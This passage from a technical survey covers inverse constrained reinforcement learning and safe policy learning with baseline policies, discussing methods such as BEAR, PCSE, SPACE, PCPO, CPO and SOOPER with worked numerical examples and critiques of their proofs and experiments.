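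| Never takes the action | Positive | Positive |
| Never takes the action | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

Of the three roads, the expert takes the ring road, which has a reward of −3. The bridge has a reward of −2, so every feasible cost function gives it a higher cost than the ring road. No feasible cost function can give the hill road a higher cost than the ring road, because the hill road's reward is only −4. The greedy method, by contrast, also forbade the hill road after ruling out the bridge.

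These conditions favour the smallest explanation, which is not always the true one. If the hill road really is closed, the true cost function lies outside the feasible set, and more samples will not change that. The conditions also exclude the true cost function in the soft-constraint driving example. The expert brakes at 40% of bends and coasts at the rest, but braking has a cost 1 higher than coasting, so the two actions cannot both have a cost advantage of zero, as the conditions require.

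To estimate the feasible set, the learner needs the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, so each sample in the analysis includes an environment step and the action the expert would choose in that state. In the guarantee, the two count as one sample, although asking an expert may take far more effort than taking a step. The learner may also have to ask about states the expert would never have entered.

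Yue, Li and Liu propose two ways to explore. BEAR, short for Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction, calculates an upper bound on the cost error for each state-action pair. The bound is larger for pairs with fewer visits. BEAR then uses the bound as a temporary reward and trains a policy to go where the uncertainty is greatest. Earlier analyses often assumed a simulator that could jump to any state on request, whereas BEAR has to travel there. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the number of samples it needs is at most of order

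$$\frac{\sigma^2\,S\,A}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic terms. The factor $\sigma$ grows with the largest possible cost and, roughly, with the largest possible reward divided by the smallest nonzero reward advantage. It also contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the whole bound grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^6$.

Halving the target error quadruples the bound. Halving the smallest reward advantage has nearly the same effect. When a forbidden action would have earned only slightly more than a legal one, it takes many observations to tell whether the expert gave up reward by avoiding it. The discount factor matters most. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent look about ten times as far ahead and multiplies the bound by roughly a million.

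The other algorithm, Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE), explores only with policies that could still turn out to be optimal. Its bound is the smaller of BEAR's and one that replaces $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ with

$$\left(\frac{6\,\varepsilon_{\text{previous}}+h_C}{\text{smallest cost advantage}}\right)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{previous}}$ is the error after the previous round. A strict cost limit therefore makes the constraint easier to learn, as does a large difference in cost between the best actions and the rest. In grid worlds, Yue, Li and Liu found that PCSE recovered the true constraints better than six other strategies.

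Learning faster can also mean taking more risks. Yue, Li and Liu point out that a policy that earns more reward than the expert must be breaking a constraint, while one that earns the same or less may or may not be. The most informative trajectories are therefore the ones most likely to be unsafe. PCSE saves samples partly by concentrating on policies with high potential reward, which is reasonable in a simulator but could be dangerous outside one.

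The bounds also apply only to finite numbers of states and actions. They show which features make a problem hard, but they cannot predict how many steps a robot with 113 continuous state variables will need.

### Absorbing the multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues reduce the work by removing the middle level of the game. The multiplier and the cost function affect the policy only through their product, $\lambda C$. If the learner may use any cost function that is a nonnegative multiple of an allowed one, then $\tilde C=\lambda C$ is itself an allowed cost function. Every choice of a multiplier and a cost function therefore has the same effect as a single choice of $\tilde C$. In the other direction, any $\tilde C$ is the same as the pair $(\tilde C, 1)$. The three-level game thus has the same value as

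$$\max_{\tilde C}\;\min_\pi\;\big[J_{R-\tilde C}(\pi_E)-J_{R-\tilde C}(\pi)\big].$$

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner knows part of the reward and infers only a correction to it. Hugessen and colleagues require the cost functions to form a convex cone, but this step of the proof uses only the scaling property. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* had already treated the constraint as a leftover part of the reward, but its method also learns the task reward.

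In the driving example, a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 2 become a single penalty of 2 for braking, so the network that learns the penalty must be able to output 2. The usual network ends in a sigmoid, which keeps every cost below 1. Braking would then still earn at least 2, compared with 1 for coasting, and the car would brake at every bend. Deleting the multiplier from the older algorithm without also replacing the sigmoid would therefore fail.

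Hugessen and colleagues tried two replacements for the sigmoid. The first clips the network's output to between 0 and 20 and rescales the rewards so that a maximum cost of 20 should be enough. Clipping technically breaks the scaling condition. The second uses an output with no upper limit and penalises the squared cost of the states and actions in the expert's demonstrations. This keeps those costs near zero but lets costs grow elsewhere.

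Policies can differ even when the game values are equal. With a penalty of 2, braking and coasting are equally good, so an unconstrained agent might brake at every bend or none, while the constrained agent brakes at 40% of them. Adding a reward for randomness removes the tie. If that reward has a weight of 1, a penalty of 2.41 makes the unconstrained agent brake at 40% of bends too. Hugessen and colleagues train their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that includes such a reward.

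They also prove a stronger result, that a solution to the ordinary inverse problem solves the constrained one. The result requires rewards and costs to be weighted sums of the same fixed features, with no limits on the weights. The published proof treats the total of each feature as if it could vary independently of the others, which is generally false. But the result still holds if the learner can choose any policy, because the occupancy measures then form a convex set and the totals are linear in them. Unlimited weights conflict with Kim and colleagues' convergence guarantee, which requires a bounded set of cost functions. Hugessen and colleagues reply that neural networks rarely satisfy the conditions for that guarantee.

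### What removing a level achieved

Hugessen and colleagues tested their method on the five robot tasks from the constraint-inference benchmark, with five seeds per task. They compared it with the maximum-entropy loop, which has a multiplier, and with the GAIL variant. Even the simplest version of their method had fewer violations than the maximum-entropy loop on most summary measures.

The full version adds a penalty on the demonstrations' costs, separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodic resets of part of the network. It earned significantly more reward before the first violation than the maximum-entropy loop on all four summary measures, and had significantly fewer violations on all but one. Most of the improvement over the simplest version came from the penalty. The separate estimates and the resets helped slightly, and only when used together.

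The results were less clear on individual tasks. On three of the five, at least one version of the new method earned clearly more reward than the maximum-entropy loop at a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped. When some of HalfCheetah's demonstrations contained violations, the new method earned more reward on average, but the difference was significant only when 20% of trajectories were unsafe, not at 50% or 80%.

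These experiments do not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because the new method uses SAC while the maximum-entropy loop uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes much less use of old experience. Hugessen and colleagues tried the older loop with SAC, but none of six settings worked consistently across the tasks. They conclude only that the simpler method can be competitive.

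The experiments also do not show how much computation the simplification saves. The paper gives no running time for the maximum-entropy loop, and its learning curves do not show that training generally takes fewer steps. The clearest saving is in tuning. Hugessen and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate of the cost function, trying two values per task, while the earlier methods used many task-specific settings. Each additional setting tried requires another full training run, so reducing tuning could save more computation than any change within a run.

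*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* tests the method further on small robot cars in Duckietown, a model town for driving research. The reward for speed was given, and the method had to learn the rule of staying in the right-hand lane. Training took 4 million simulated steps for each of three seeds. On the larger loop of road, the car spent almost twice as much time in the correct lane as one trained on speed alone. It left the lane more often than cars trained with hand-designed rewards or a fully inferred reward, but those cars made little progress. A real robot then completed a few turns using the best policy from simulation. The test did not include the older kind of method, which uses a multiplier, so it is evidence that the simpler method is useful but not that it is better.

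### When the saved multiplier is needed again

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this shortcut, which they call inverse reward correction, with learning an explicit cost function. They assume finitely many states and actions, with samples spread evenly over them. Their bound on the number of samples grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for reward correction and $1/(1-\gamma)^6$ for an explicit cost. The difference is a factor of 100 at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. They attribute the larger bound to the extra work of estimating which actions would have earned more than the expert's.

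The gap between the bounds can be even wider, because the bound for explicit costs also grows when the smallest reward advantage is small. But both are upper bounds, so the gap does not prove that learning explicit costs needs more samples. Proving that would require a lower bound for explicit costs. More direct evidence comes from the grid-world experiments, where reward correction converged in fewer iterations in the original environments. The two papers therefore agree on training efficiency.

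Cost functions and reward corrections differ when the task changes. A penalty that explains the expert's choice can be too small once the rewards change, as in the earlier example of two routes. Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that, for hard constraints, any cost function in the feasible set keeps an agent away from forbidden state-action pairs that are more rewarding than the expert's choice in both the old and the new environment. Reward corrections have no such guarantee.

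To test this, they learned from experts in four grid worlds with a reward of 1 at the goal. In the new versions, the reward was between 2 and 15, and the share of random moves rose from 5% to 10%. Agents with the learned cost functions reached zero violations and earned about as much as the experts, while agents with the learned corrections broke the rules.

Hugessen and colleagues, however, do not recommend keeping the old penalty. They note that their learned function equals the explicit cost up to a constant factor, so an engineer can use it as a cost in the new task and train a new multiplier. In the driving example, suppose the learned penalty for braking is 2, and the reward for arriving fast and braking rises from 3 to 6. With the old penalty, braking earns 4 and coasting earns 1, so the car brakes at every bend. If the engineer treats the penalty as a cost, the expert's total cost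 is $5\times0.4\times2=4$, which becomes the limit. Training then raises the multiplier to 2.5, and the car again brakes at 40% of bends.

The grid-world comparison added the old correction to the new reward, so it shows the danger of reusing a fixed penalty but does not test this remedy. The remedy brings the multiplier back, but only in training for the new task, outside the search for the cost function. It also needs the correction to separate safe from unsafe behaviour cleanly. A correction that gives small bonuses or penalties to legal states can explain the expert's behaviour perfectly and still be a poor constraint. Penalising any cost assigned to states the expert visits should help, but only in those states.

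The safety guarantee for explicit costs does not cover a forbidden action that was unattractive in the original task, such as the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed. The guarantee also does not hold for soft constraints, because changes in the environment can alter how much cost a policy accumulates. Yue, Wang and colleagues still prefer explicit costs in that case, because a higher reward can offset a penalty but not a limit on cost.

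A safe policy may also be needlessly cautious. For hard constraints, Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that a learned cost function leads to nearly optimal behaviour in a new environment if the new transitions are similar enough to the old ones and the cost function still performs well with the new reward and the old transitions. The guarantee therefore does not cover reuse in a very different environment. The proof also requires random exploration that reaches every allowed state.

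### Solving for the constraint without training a policy

An engineer who has equations for the dynamics and the objective may be able to avoid policy training altogether. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any optimal solution to their control problem must satisfy. At such a solution, any remaining gradient in the objective must be balanced by constraints, and only constraints that the solution has reached can contribute to that balance.

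Suppose a robot is meant to minimise its squared distance to position 10 but stops at 6, where moving further would still reduce the objective at a rate of 8 per unit. A candidate constraint explains this stop if its multiplier balances that rate and is zero unless the robot is at the constraint's limit. The method scores each candidate by its KKT residual, the sum of the squared violations of these two conditions. The constraint $x\le 6$ has a residual of 0 with a multiplier of 8. The robot is not at the limit of $x\le 7$, so no multiplier meets both conditions, and the lowest possible residual is 32.

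The algorithm alternates between two least-squares problems, solving for the multipliers with the constraint fixed, then for the constraint with the multipliers fixed. Neither problem requires a simulator or a trained policy. The procedure always converges, but possibly only to a local optimum, so the starting guess can matter. If the number of constraints is unknown, the algorithm adds them one at a time until the residual stops falling by more than a chosen threshold.

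Papadimitriou and Li assume optimal demonstrations, known linear dynamics, a known quadratic objective and constraints with flat boundaries. They show that if the state has $n$ dimensions, the learner can recover a constraint exactly from $n$ linearly independent observed states that it knows touch that constraint. In simulations, their method inferred less restrictive constraints than a recent alternative, with similar safety.

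These assumptions suit a robot arm or vehicle with a good linear model better than the racing game, where the agent sees only the screen. The method also depends heavily on the demonstrator. If the robot stopped at 6 because its operator was distracted, solving the equations would still give the same constraint, with a residual of zero.

### Learning from recorded data

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* suggests learning constraints from logs alone for systems such as industrial plants, where even a simulator may be hard to build. Such offline learning takes no new environment steps, so it causes no new violations during training. Hugessen and colleagues see their reduction as a way to do this, because researchers could adapt existing offline methods for inferring rewards, but they did not test it.

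Learning a cost function requires information about the reward other actions would have earned. Expert logs contain few examples of those actions, so the information must come from another source. In the three-road example, recordings of the ring road alone do not show where the bridge leads or how long it takes to cross.

One source of alternative behaviour is a larger set of recordings that includes less careful behaviour, which ICSDICE uses. Training then causes no new accidents, but the data may exist only because someone behaved unsafely earlier. Another source is a learned model of the system's dynamics, which Zhang and colleagues use. The model becomes less reliable as simulated behaviour moves further from the recordings, so it is still hard to infer a rule against behaviour that is rewarding but far from what was recorded.

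An offline method replaces environment steps with assumptions about the recordings or the model. It may not reduce processor time, because the program still has to fit the cost function and often a policy or value function. It makes most sense when trials are dangerous and varied recordings already exist.

### Asking for better demonstrations

If expert time is the main limit, the learner can choose more informative demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm uses the KKT conditions to find where each demonstration touched the constraint boundary and which way the boundary faces there. It fits the Gaussian process to these points and samples several boundaries consistent with them.

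The algorithm finds the most uncertain point on each of these boundaries. It then picks a start and a goal that should make the demonstrator's best path touch the real constraint near that point. If an obstacle bulges outwards, for example, a start and goal on either side of the bulge force the path to bend around it. Boundaries that curve inwards need a different placement, and since the shape is unknown in advance, the algorithm requests demonstrations with both placements.

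The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated vehicles, including a quadcopter with a 12-dimensional state, and on a real robot arm with seven joints. It inferred the constraints more accurately than a version that chose starts and goals at random. It did so by getting more information from each demonstration, which requires solving extra optimisation problems between demonstrations. The extra computation is worthwhile when an hour of an expert's time costs more than an hour of computing.

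The method assumes that the dynamics and the objective are known and that each demonstration is at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. It also needs a demonstrator who can start from any point the algorithm selects. Existing recordings cannot meet that requirement, and a human driver might reasonably refuse some of the starting points.

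## Using a baseline policy when the constraint is known

If the cost function and its limit are already known, the learner doesn't have to infer them, and the demonstrator doesn't have to be an expert. The baseline policy only needs to contain something useful about the task. In the racing game, the human player's recordings show how to steer round a bend, but they also include braking that the player chose freely. The agent should therefore follow the baseline in some respects and depart from it in others, but the recordings don't show which.

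Yang and colleagues designed SPACE (Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration) for learning with a baseline policy and a known constraint. Each update first changes the policy to increase reward, then moves it back towards the baseline if it is too far away, and finally moves it back within the cost limit if it exceeds that limit.

### The three steps of an update

SPACE begins each update by running the current policy $\pi^k$ and recording its rewards, its costs and its divergence from the baseline. The reward step then uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO; Schulman et al., 2015) to look for the largest gain in reward among policies whose average KL divergence from $\pi^k$ is at most a small number $\delta$. The search stays within this trust region because data from $\pi^k$ are of little use for predicting how a very different policy would perform.

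The baseline step replaces the result with the nearest policy whose total divergence from the baseline, $J_D$, is at most $h_D$. Moving to the nearest point of a set is called projection. The cost step is another projection, this time onto the constraint set:

$$\pi^{k+\frac13}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^k)\big]\le\delta,$$

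$$\pi^{k+\frac23}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ M\big(\pi,\pi^{k+\frac13}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_D(\pi)\le h_D,$$

$$\pi^{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\ M\big(\pi,\pi^{k+\frac23}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le h_C.$$

Here $A_R$ is the reward advantage over $\pi^k$, and $M$ is either the KL divergence or the Euclidean distance between the two networks' weights. The algorithm estimates $J_D$ and $J_C$ for a new policy from the data that $\pi^k$ produced. Each projection leaves the policy unchanged if it already meets that projection's condition. The cost step comes last, so the cost limit takes priority when the two conditions conflict.

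For a neural network, SPACE replaces each quantity with a local approximation. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights, and let $g$, $a$ and $c$ be the gradients of reward, divergence and cost. The baseline condition becomes $a\cdot x+b\le 0$ with $b=J_D(\pi^k)-h_D$, and the cost condition becomes $c\cdot x+d\le 0$ with $d=J_C(\pi^k)-h_C$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's choices, and the trust region is $\tfrac12x^\top Fx\le\delta$.

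As an example, consider a policy with two weights, where $F$ is the identity matrix, $g=(3,4)$ and $\delta=0.5$. The trust region is then a circle of radius 1, and the reward step goes to its edge in the direction of $g$, which gives $x=(0.6,0.8)$. If the baseline condition has $a=(0,1)$ and $b=-0.5$, the second weight may rise by at most 0.5, so the projection moves $x$ to $(0.6,0.5)$. If the cost condition has $c=(1,0)$ and $d=-0.2$, the first weight may rise by at most 0.2, and the update ends at $(0.2,0.5)$. The predicted gain in reward, $g\cdot x$, falls from 5 to 3.8 with the baseline condition and then to 2.6 with the cost condition, a total reduction of almost half.

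### When the two corrections interfere

The closed form that Yang and colleagues print for the whole update is

$$x=uF^{-1}g-\Big(\frac{u\,a^\top F^{-1}g+b}{a^\top L^{-1}a}\Big)^{+}L^{-1}a-\Big(\frac{u\,c^\top F^{-1}g+d}{c^\top L^{-1}c}\Big)^{+}L^{-1}c,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}},$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ turns negative numbers into zero, and $L$ is $F$ for the KL projection or the identity matrix for the distance between weights. The formula has no term that links $a$ and $c$. If the cost step really started from the result of the baseline step, such a term would appear, because the first correction changes how much of the second is necessary. The derivation in the paper's appendix explains the gap. To save computation, it projects the policy from the reward step onto the constraint set, instead of the policy from the baseline step, and then adds the two corrections together.

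In the example this makes no difference, since $a$ and $c$ are at right angles. If the cost condition is changed to $c=(1,-0.5)$ and $d=-0.1$, the printed formula gives $(0.52,0.54)$, where $c\cdot x+d=0.15$, so the predicted cost is 0.15 above the limit. Projecting in sequence gives $(0.4,0.6)$, which meets the limit exactly but lies slightly outside the region around the baseline. With $c=(1,0.5)$, the printed formula instead gives a point 0.15 further below the limit than necessary, and the reward gain is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the sequential version.

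The formula therefore exceeds the limit when $a$ and $c$ point in opposing directions, so that moving towards the baseline raises the cost. We should expect this when the baseline breaks the constraint, which is the case SPACE was built for. The overshoot equals the size of the baseline correction times $-c^\top L^{-1}a$, so it is largest when the policy is far outside the region around the baseline. It matters less in later updates, because the algorithm measures the cost again at each update and a growing $h_D$ eventually switches the baseline correction off. The algorithm already computes $L^{-1}a$, so accounting for the interaction takes little more than one extra dot product.

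### Loosening the tie to the baseline

A fixed $h_D$ can fail in two ways, and the two-state driving example shows both. Suppose the baseline brakes at 80% of bends and has a cost of 4, while the limit is 2. With $h_D=1$, the region around the baseline contains only policies that brake at about 52% of bends or more, and the lowest cost among them is 2.6. No policy is both in the region and within the limit, so the baseline step keeps pulling the agent over the limit. The region doesn't reach the constraint set until $h_D$ is about 1.9.

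Suppose the baseline is cautious and brakes at 10% of bends. With $h_D=0.5$, the agent is safe but can brake at no more than about 26% of bends, which earns 12.6. It cannot reach the best policy within the limit, which brakes at 40% of bends and earns 14.

SPACE starts with a small $h_D$ and raises it whenever the cost has risen since the previous update or the reward has fallen. Rising cost suggests that the baseline is drawing the agent out of the constraint set, and falling reward suggests that it is holding the agent back. The new value is

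$$h_D^{k+1}=h_D^k+v\,\big(J_C(\pi^k)-h_C\big)^2.$$

Yang and colleagues set $v$ to 10. If the policy's cost is 0.7 and the limit is 0.5, $h_D$ rises from 3 to $3+10\times0.2^2=3.4$.

The squared gap makes the rule sensitive to the units of cost. In the racing game the limit is 5 and $h_D$ also starts at 5, so an agent that brakes eight times on average would raise $h_D$ by 90 in one update. An agent exactly at the limit would not raise $h_D$, even if its reward were falling. In the experiments, however, changing $v$ had little effect on performance, probably because the rule can raise $h_D$ again at any later update.

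The rule comes from a lemma that is supposed to guarantee that the enlarged region reaches the edge of the constraint set. The proof bounds the distance to that edge from below, so it shows that $h_D$ must grow by at least a certain amount, but not that this amount is enough. The evidence that the rule works comes from the experiments.

### Projection without a baseline

SPACE extends PCPO, an algorithm that the same four researchers introduced in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020). PCPO has the reward step and the cost step but no baseline. They designed it as an alternative to constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. CPO solves a single problem, maximizing the gain in reward among policies that are inside the trust region and meet the cost condition.

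When such policies exist, CPO makes better use of an update. With the numbers from the first example and no baseline, CPO would step to $(0.2,0.98)$ for a predicted gain of 4.5, while PCPO would stop at $(0.2,0.8)$ for a gain of 3.8. But if the policy is already well over the limit, with $d=1.5$, the first weight has to fall by 1.5. The trust region only extends to 1, so CPO's problem has no solution, and CPO falls back on a step that reduces cost and ignores reward, here $(-1,0)$. PCPO still takes its reward step and then projects, which gives $(-1.5,0.8)$. This meets the cost condition and keeps the useful change in the second weight, but it lies outside the trust region, where the approximations are less reliable. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a newer algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning, similarly says that separating the steps simplifies the update but leaves the constraint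 unenforced until the reward step is over.

PCPO comes with a bound on the damage from one update. If the current policy is within the limit and the constraint set is convex, the next policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi^{k+1})\le h_C+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is very loose. With $\delta=10^{-4}$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about $140\,\epsilon_C$. It grows further if the current policy is already over the limit.

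In practice, PCPO did much better than this. Across two robot tasks and two traffic tasks, it averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. It can also handle several constraints by projecting onto each in turn, so an engineer could add closeness to a baseline as another constraint. That would amount to SPACE with a fixed $h_D$, which has the two problems described above.

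### Penalties and pre-training

A more common method subtracts a penalty for departing from the baseline, so the agent maximises $J_R-\lambda J_D$. This penalty always pushes the agent toward the baseline, even when the agent is already close to it and the baseline is wrong. SPACE's projection acts only when the divergence exceeds $h_D$.

Engineers often reduce the weight $\lambda$ over time so that the baseline's influence fades during training. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with a rule-based driving controller, and also adds the controller's driving to the agent's stored experience. The weight fades on a preset schedule, whereas SPACE adjusts $h_D$ in response to the agent's cost and reward.

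Another option is pre-training, in which the agent first imitates the baseline until it earns about as much reward, and then trains on the reward alone. But imitation can leave the policy almost deterministic. If the imitated policy brakes at 99.9% of bends, the agent will try coasting at only one bend in a thousand and take a long time to find out whether coasting is better. An agent trained with a penalty or a projection can learn from the baseline and its own experience at the same time.

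### How SPACE performed

Yang and colleagues compared SPACE with PCPO and with versions of CPO and PCPO that add an imitation penalty with a fixed or fading weight. They ran each algorithm five times on each task. In the gather and circle tasks, they used a simple point-shaped robot and the four-legged Ant.

| Task | Reward | Constraint | Cost limit | Initial $h_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Few red apples | 0.5 (point), 0.2 (Ant) | 3 |
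| Circle | Moving fast round a wide circle | Staying in a narrower safe strip | 5 | 5 |
| Traffic grid | High average speed | No light red for over 7 seconds at a time | 0 | 10 |
| Bottleneck | High outflow of vehicles | No human driver slow for over 10 seconds at a time | 0 | 10 |
| Car racing | Visiting track tiles | At most five uses of the brake | 5 | 5 |

The experiments used three kinds of trained baseline: one with almost no cost, one with a cost above the limit, and one with a cost close to the limit. The racing task used the policy derived from human play.

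On average, SPACE had 10 times fewer violations than the competing methods and earned 40% more reward. It was the only algorithm to satisfy the constraint in all the main comparisons, and it got within the limit at least twice as fast as the others. In the bottleneck and racing tasks, it earned at least 10% more reward than the best competing method. In the traffic grid it finished with less reward, but the algorithms that earned more broke the constraint by leaving drivers waiting at red lights for too long.

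The choice of baseline affected the speed of learning more than the final result. On the gather and circle tasks, SPACE met the limit with both the cautious baseline and the one that broke the constraint. The constraint-breaking baseline earned more reward, so it helped more at the start. When an agent began over the limit, the cautious baseline brought it back within the limit sooner. With Ant, both baselines led to the same final reward.

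Adjusting $h_D$ mattered most where the baseline was worst. In the circle task with Ant, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward as a version with a fixed $h_D$, and its policy ended up far from the baseline. In the gather task with the point robot, the two versions earned the same reward, and the agent moved closer to the baseline throughout training. Starting $h_D$ at 1, 5 or 25 made little difference to average results, but in the racing game the reward varied six times as much between runs when $h_D$ started at 1 as when it started at 25. The researchers suggest that the very small region set by a small $h_D$ forces large, inaccurate projections that make the policy zigzag.

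Pre-training did worse than SPACE on most tasks. In three of the four gather and circle tests, it satisfied the constraint but seldom improved the reward. In the other test, its reward never exceeded the baseline's. In the racing game, it reached the same reward as SPACE, but more slowly and with more violations.

SPACE's advantage over fading penalties is less certain. In the gather and circle tasks, the fading versions of CPO and PCPO did about as well as SPACE or slightly better on both reward and cost, according to the paper's appendix. The printed schedule also would not fade the penalty to zero. It replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda^\beta$ at each update, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, which moves any positive weight towards 1 and leaves the paper's stated weight of 1 unchanged. The fixed and fading versions produced different results, so the researchers probably used another schedule,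 but readers cannot tell how quickly the penalty faded or whether a better schedule would have closed the gap on the harder tasks.

The comparison with PCPO also leaves out the work of obtaining a baseline. Except for the human baseline, the baselines came from earlier runs of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, and in the bottleneck task PCPO itself had trained the baseline policy. SPACE therefore started with experience that PCPO had to gather from scratch, and SPACE's total does not include the violations from those earlier runs. The test is fair for someone who already has an old controller, but the saving is smaller than the averages suggest for someone who would have to train a baseline first.

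### What the racing player could and could not teach

The racing task is closest to the practical problem because its baseline came from a person. The agent receives a 96-by-96-pixel image of the game and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The track has 281 tiles, each worth about 3.6 points. To get the baseline, the researchers trained a policy on the player's 20 minutes of recordings using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an existing algorithm that learns from stored experience.

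The human policy was useful even though its discounted reward was only about 5. The SPACE agent first moved towards it, then moved away as $h_D$ grew and reached a much higher reward. By the time its reward reached 40, the agent had accumulated a third as many violations as PCPO, the best of the other methods. Agents with a fixed imitation penalty kept moving closer to the human policy throughout training, which lowered their reward.

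The recordings could guide the agent because steering, accelerating and staying on the road are useful with or without a braking limit. The player did not know about the limit, so the agent could not have learned it from the recordings. A constraint-learning algorithm that treated the player as an expert would have inferred a limit equal to the player's usual number of brake presses.

The learner might also have ruled out fast, competent driving, because the player missed most of the available reward. SPACE avoids both errors because it takes the limit from the designer instead of inferring it from the player's driving. It uses the recordings only to choose what to try first.

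### What the theory guarantees

Yang and colleagues also prove that SPACE converges in a simplified problem. The constraint set and the region around the baseline must be convex, bounded and overlapping, and the gradient of the reward must be bounded and must not change too abruptly. SPACE then reaches a policy where no permitted direction gives more than $\epsilon$ of first-order improvement, and the number of updates it needs is at most of order $1/\epsilon^2$. The guaranteed progress per update is greater when the two sets are small, which supports starting with a small $h_D$.

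Real problems depart from these assumptions. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state and action, so the constraint set is convex in that measure. It is generally not convex in the neural network weights that SPACE adjusts. The proof also treats the region around the baseline as fixed, and it needs a step size that can't be calculated in advance because it depends on where the update will end up. The experiments used a constant $\delta$ instead.

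Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that SPACE finds the best policy. SPACE may converge to a local optimum, and $h_D$ may stop growing before the region around the baseline includes the best policy. The researchers suggest running SPACE again with its own result as the new baseline. In the bottleneck task, SPACE improved on the PCPO policy it started from, which gives some support for this approach.

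The most serious limitation for physical machines is that the agent breaks the constraint while it learns. In the gather and circle tasks with the point robot, the agent began over the limit, and each cost step relies on estimates that may be wrong. SPACE reduces the number of violations but does not rule them out. Violations are harmless when the constraint is a limit on braking in a game, but when each one could be a collision, the designer needs a simulator or a method with stronger guarantees during training.

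### Guarantees from a safe but weak policy

More recent methods offer stronger protection during training but require more of the baseline. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, which relies on an existing policy that may be slow or clumsy but must be safe. When the learner proposes an action, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total is below the limit, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy takes over.

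Suppose the cost limit is 2, there is no discounting, and a car has already incurred a cost of 1.2. If the proposed action and the safe policy after it would add at most 0.6, the total is at most 1.8 and the car may take the action. If they might add 0.9, the total could reach 2.1, so the safe policy drives instead. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty about the dynamics, which shrinks as the algorithm gathers data and gives the learner more freedom.

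SOOPER searches for better behaviour by training its learner in simulation, using a learned model of the dynamics. A simulated run ends as soon as the safe policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. Training therefore favours avoiding the takeover whenever the learner can collect more reward by itself. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and they also bound the total reward lost during learning.

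The proof requires known limits on how abruptly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and a model whose error margins contain the true dynamics. The experiments used neural networks, for which nobody can completely verify such margins. SOOPER still did better than competing methods on standard benchmarks and also worked on real hardware. The safe policy must satisfy the constraint under every version of the dynamics that is plausible under the initial model. The driver who brakes at 80% of bends would not meet this requirement, but one who never brakes would, however slowly he drives.

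*SPoRt* (2025) also uses an existing policy. At each time step, it projects the learner's action distribution onto a set of permitted distributions around this base policy, and the agent can follow the result safely even during training. The projection is geometrically similar to SPACE's baseline step, but *SPoRt* stays close to the base policy to keep the agent safe, whereas SPACE uses closeness to the baseline as guidance and relaxes it when the cost rises.

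### Deciding moment by moment whom to follow

When the existing policy may be unsafe, an algorithm can still choose between its action and the learner's at each step. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot hands, using a guide policy trained on recorded data. The algorithm tracks how much of the cost limit remains in the current episode. It estimates the future cost of each action, assuming the learner acts from then on. It takes the guide's action if the estimated cost is within the remaining limit and exceeds that of the learner's action by no more than a chosen margin.

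Suppose the remaining budget is 0.5, the guide's action would lead to a cost of 0.4, and the learner's to a cost of 0.1. Both actions fit the budget, but with a margin of 0.2 the algorithm picks the learner's, because the guide's cost is higher by 0.3, which exceeds the margin. If neither action fits, the algorithm picks the one with the lower cost. The guide may act at fewer steps as training continues, so the learner eventually acts alone.

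An early mistake therefore makes the algorithm more cautious for the rest of the episode, whereas SPACE adjusts only between updates, based on averages over many episodes. The protection is weaker than SOOPER's, however. Yu and colleagues prove that, after an action that fits the budget, the expected total cost exceeds the limit by at most the error in the cost estimate. That error may be large early in training, and the bound does not apply when neither action fits the budget.

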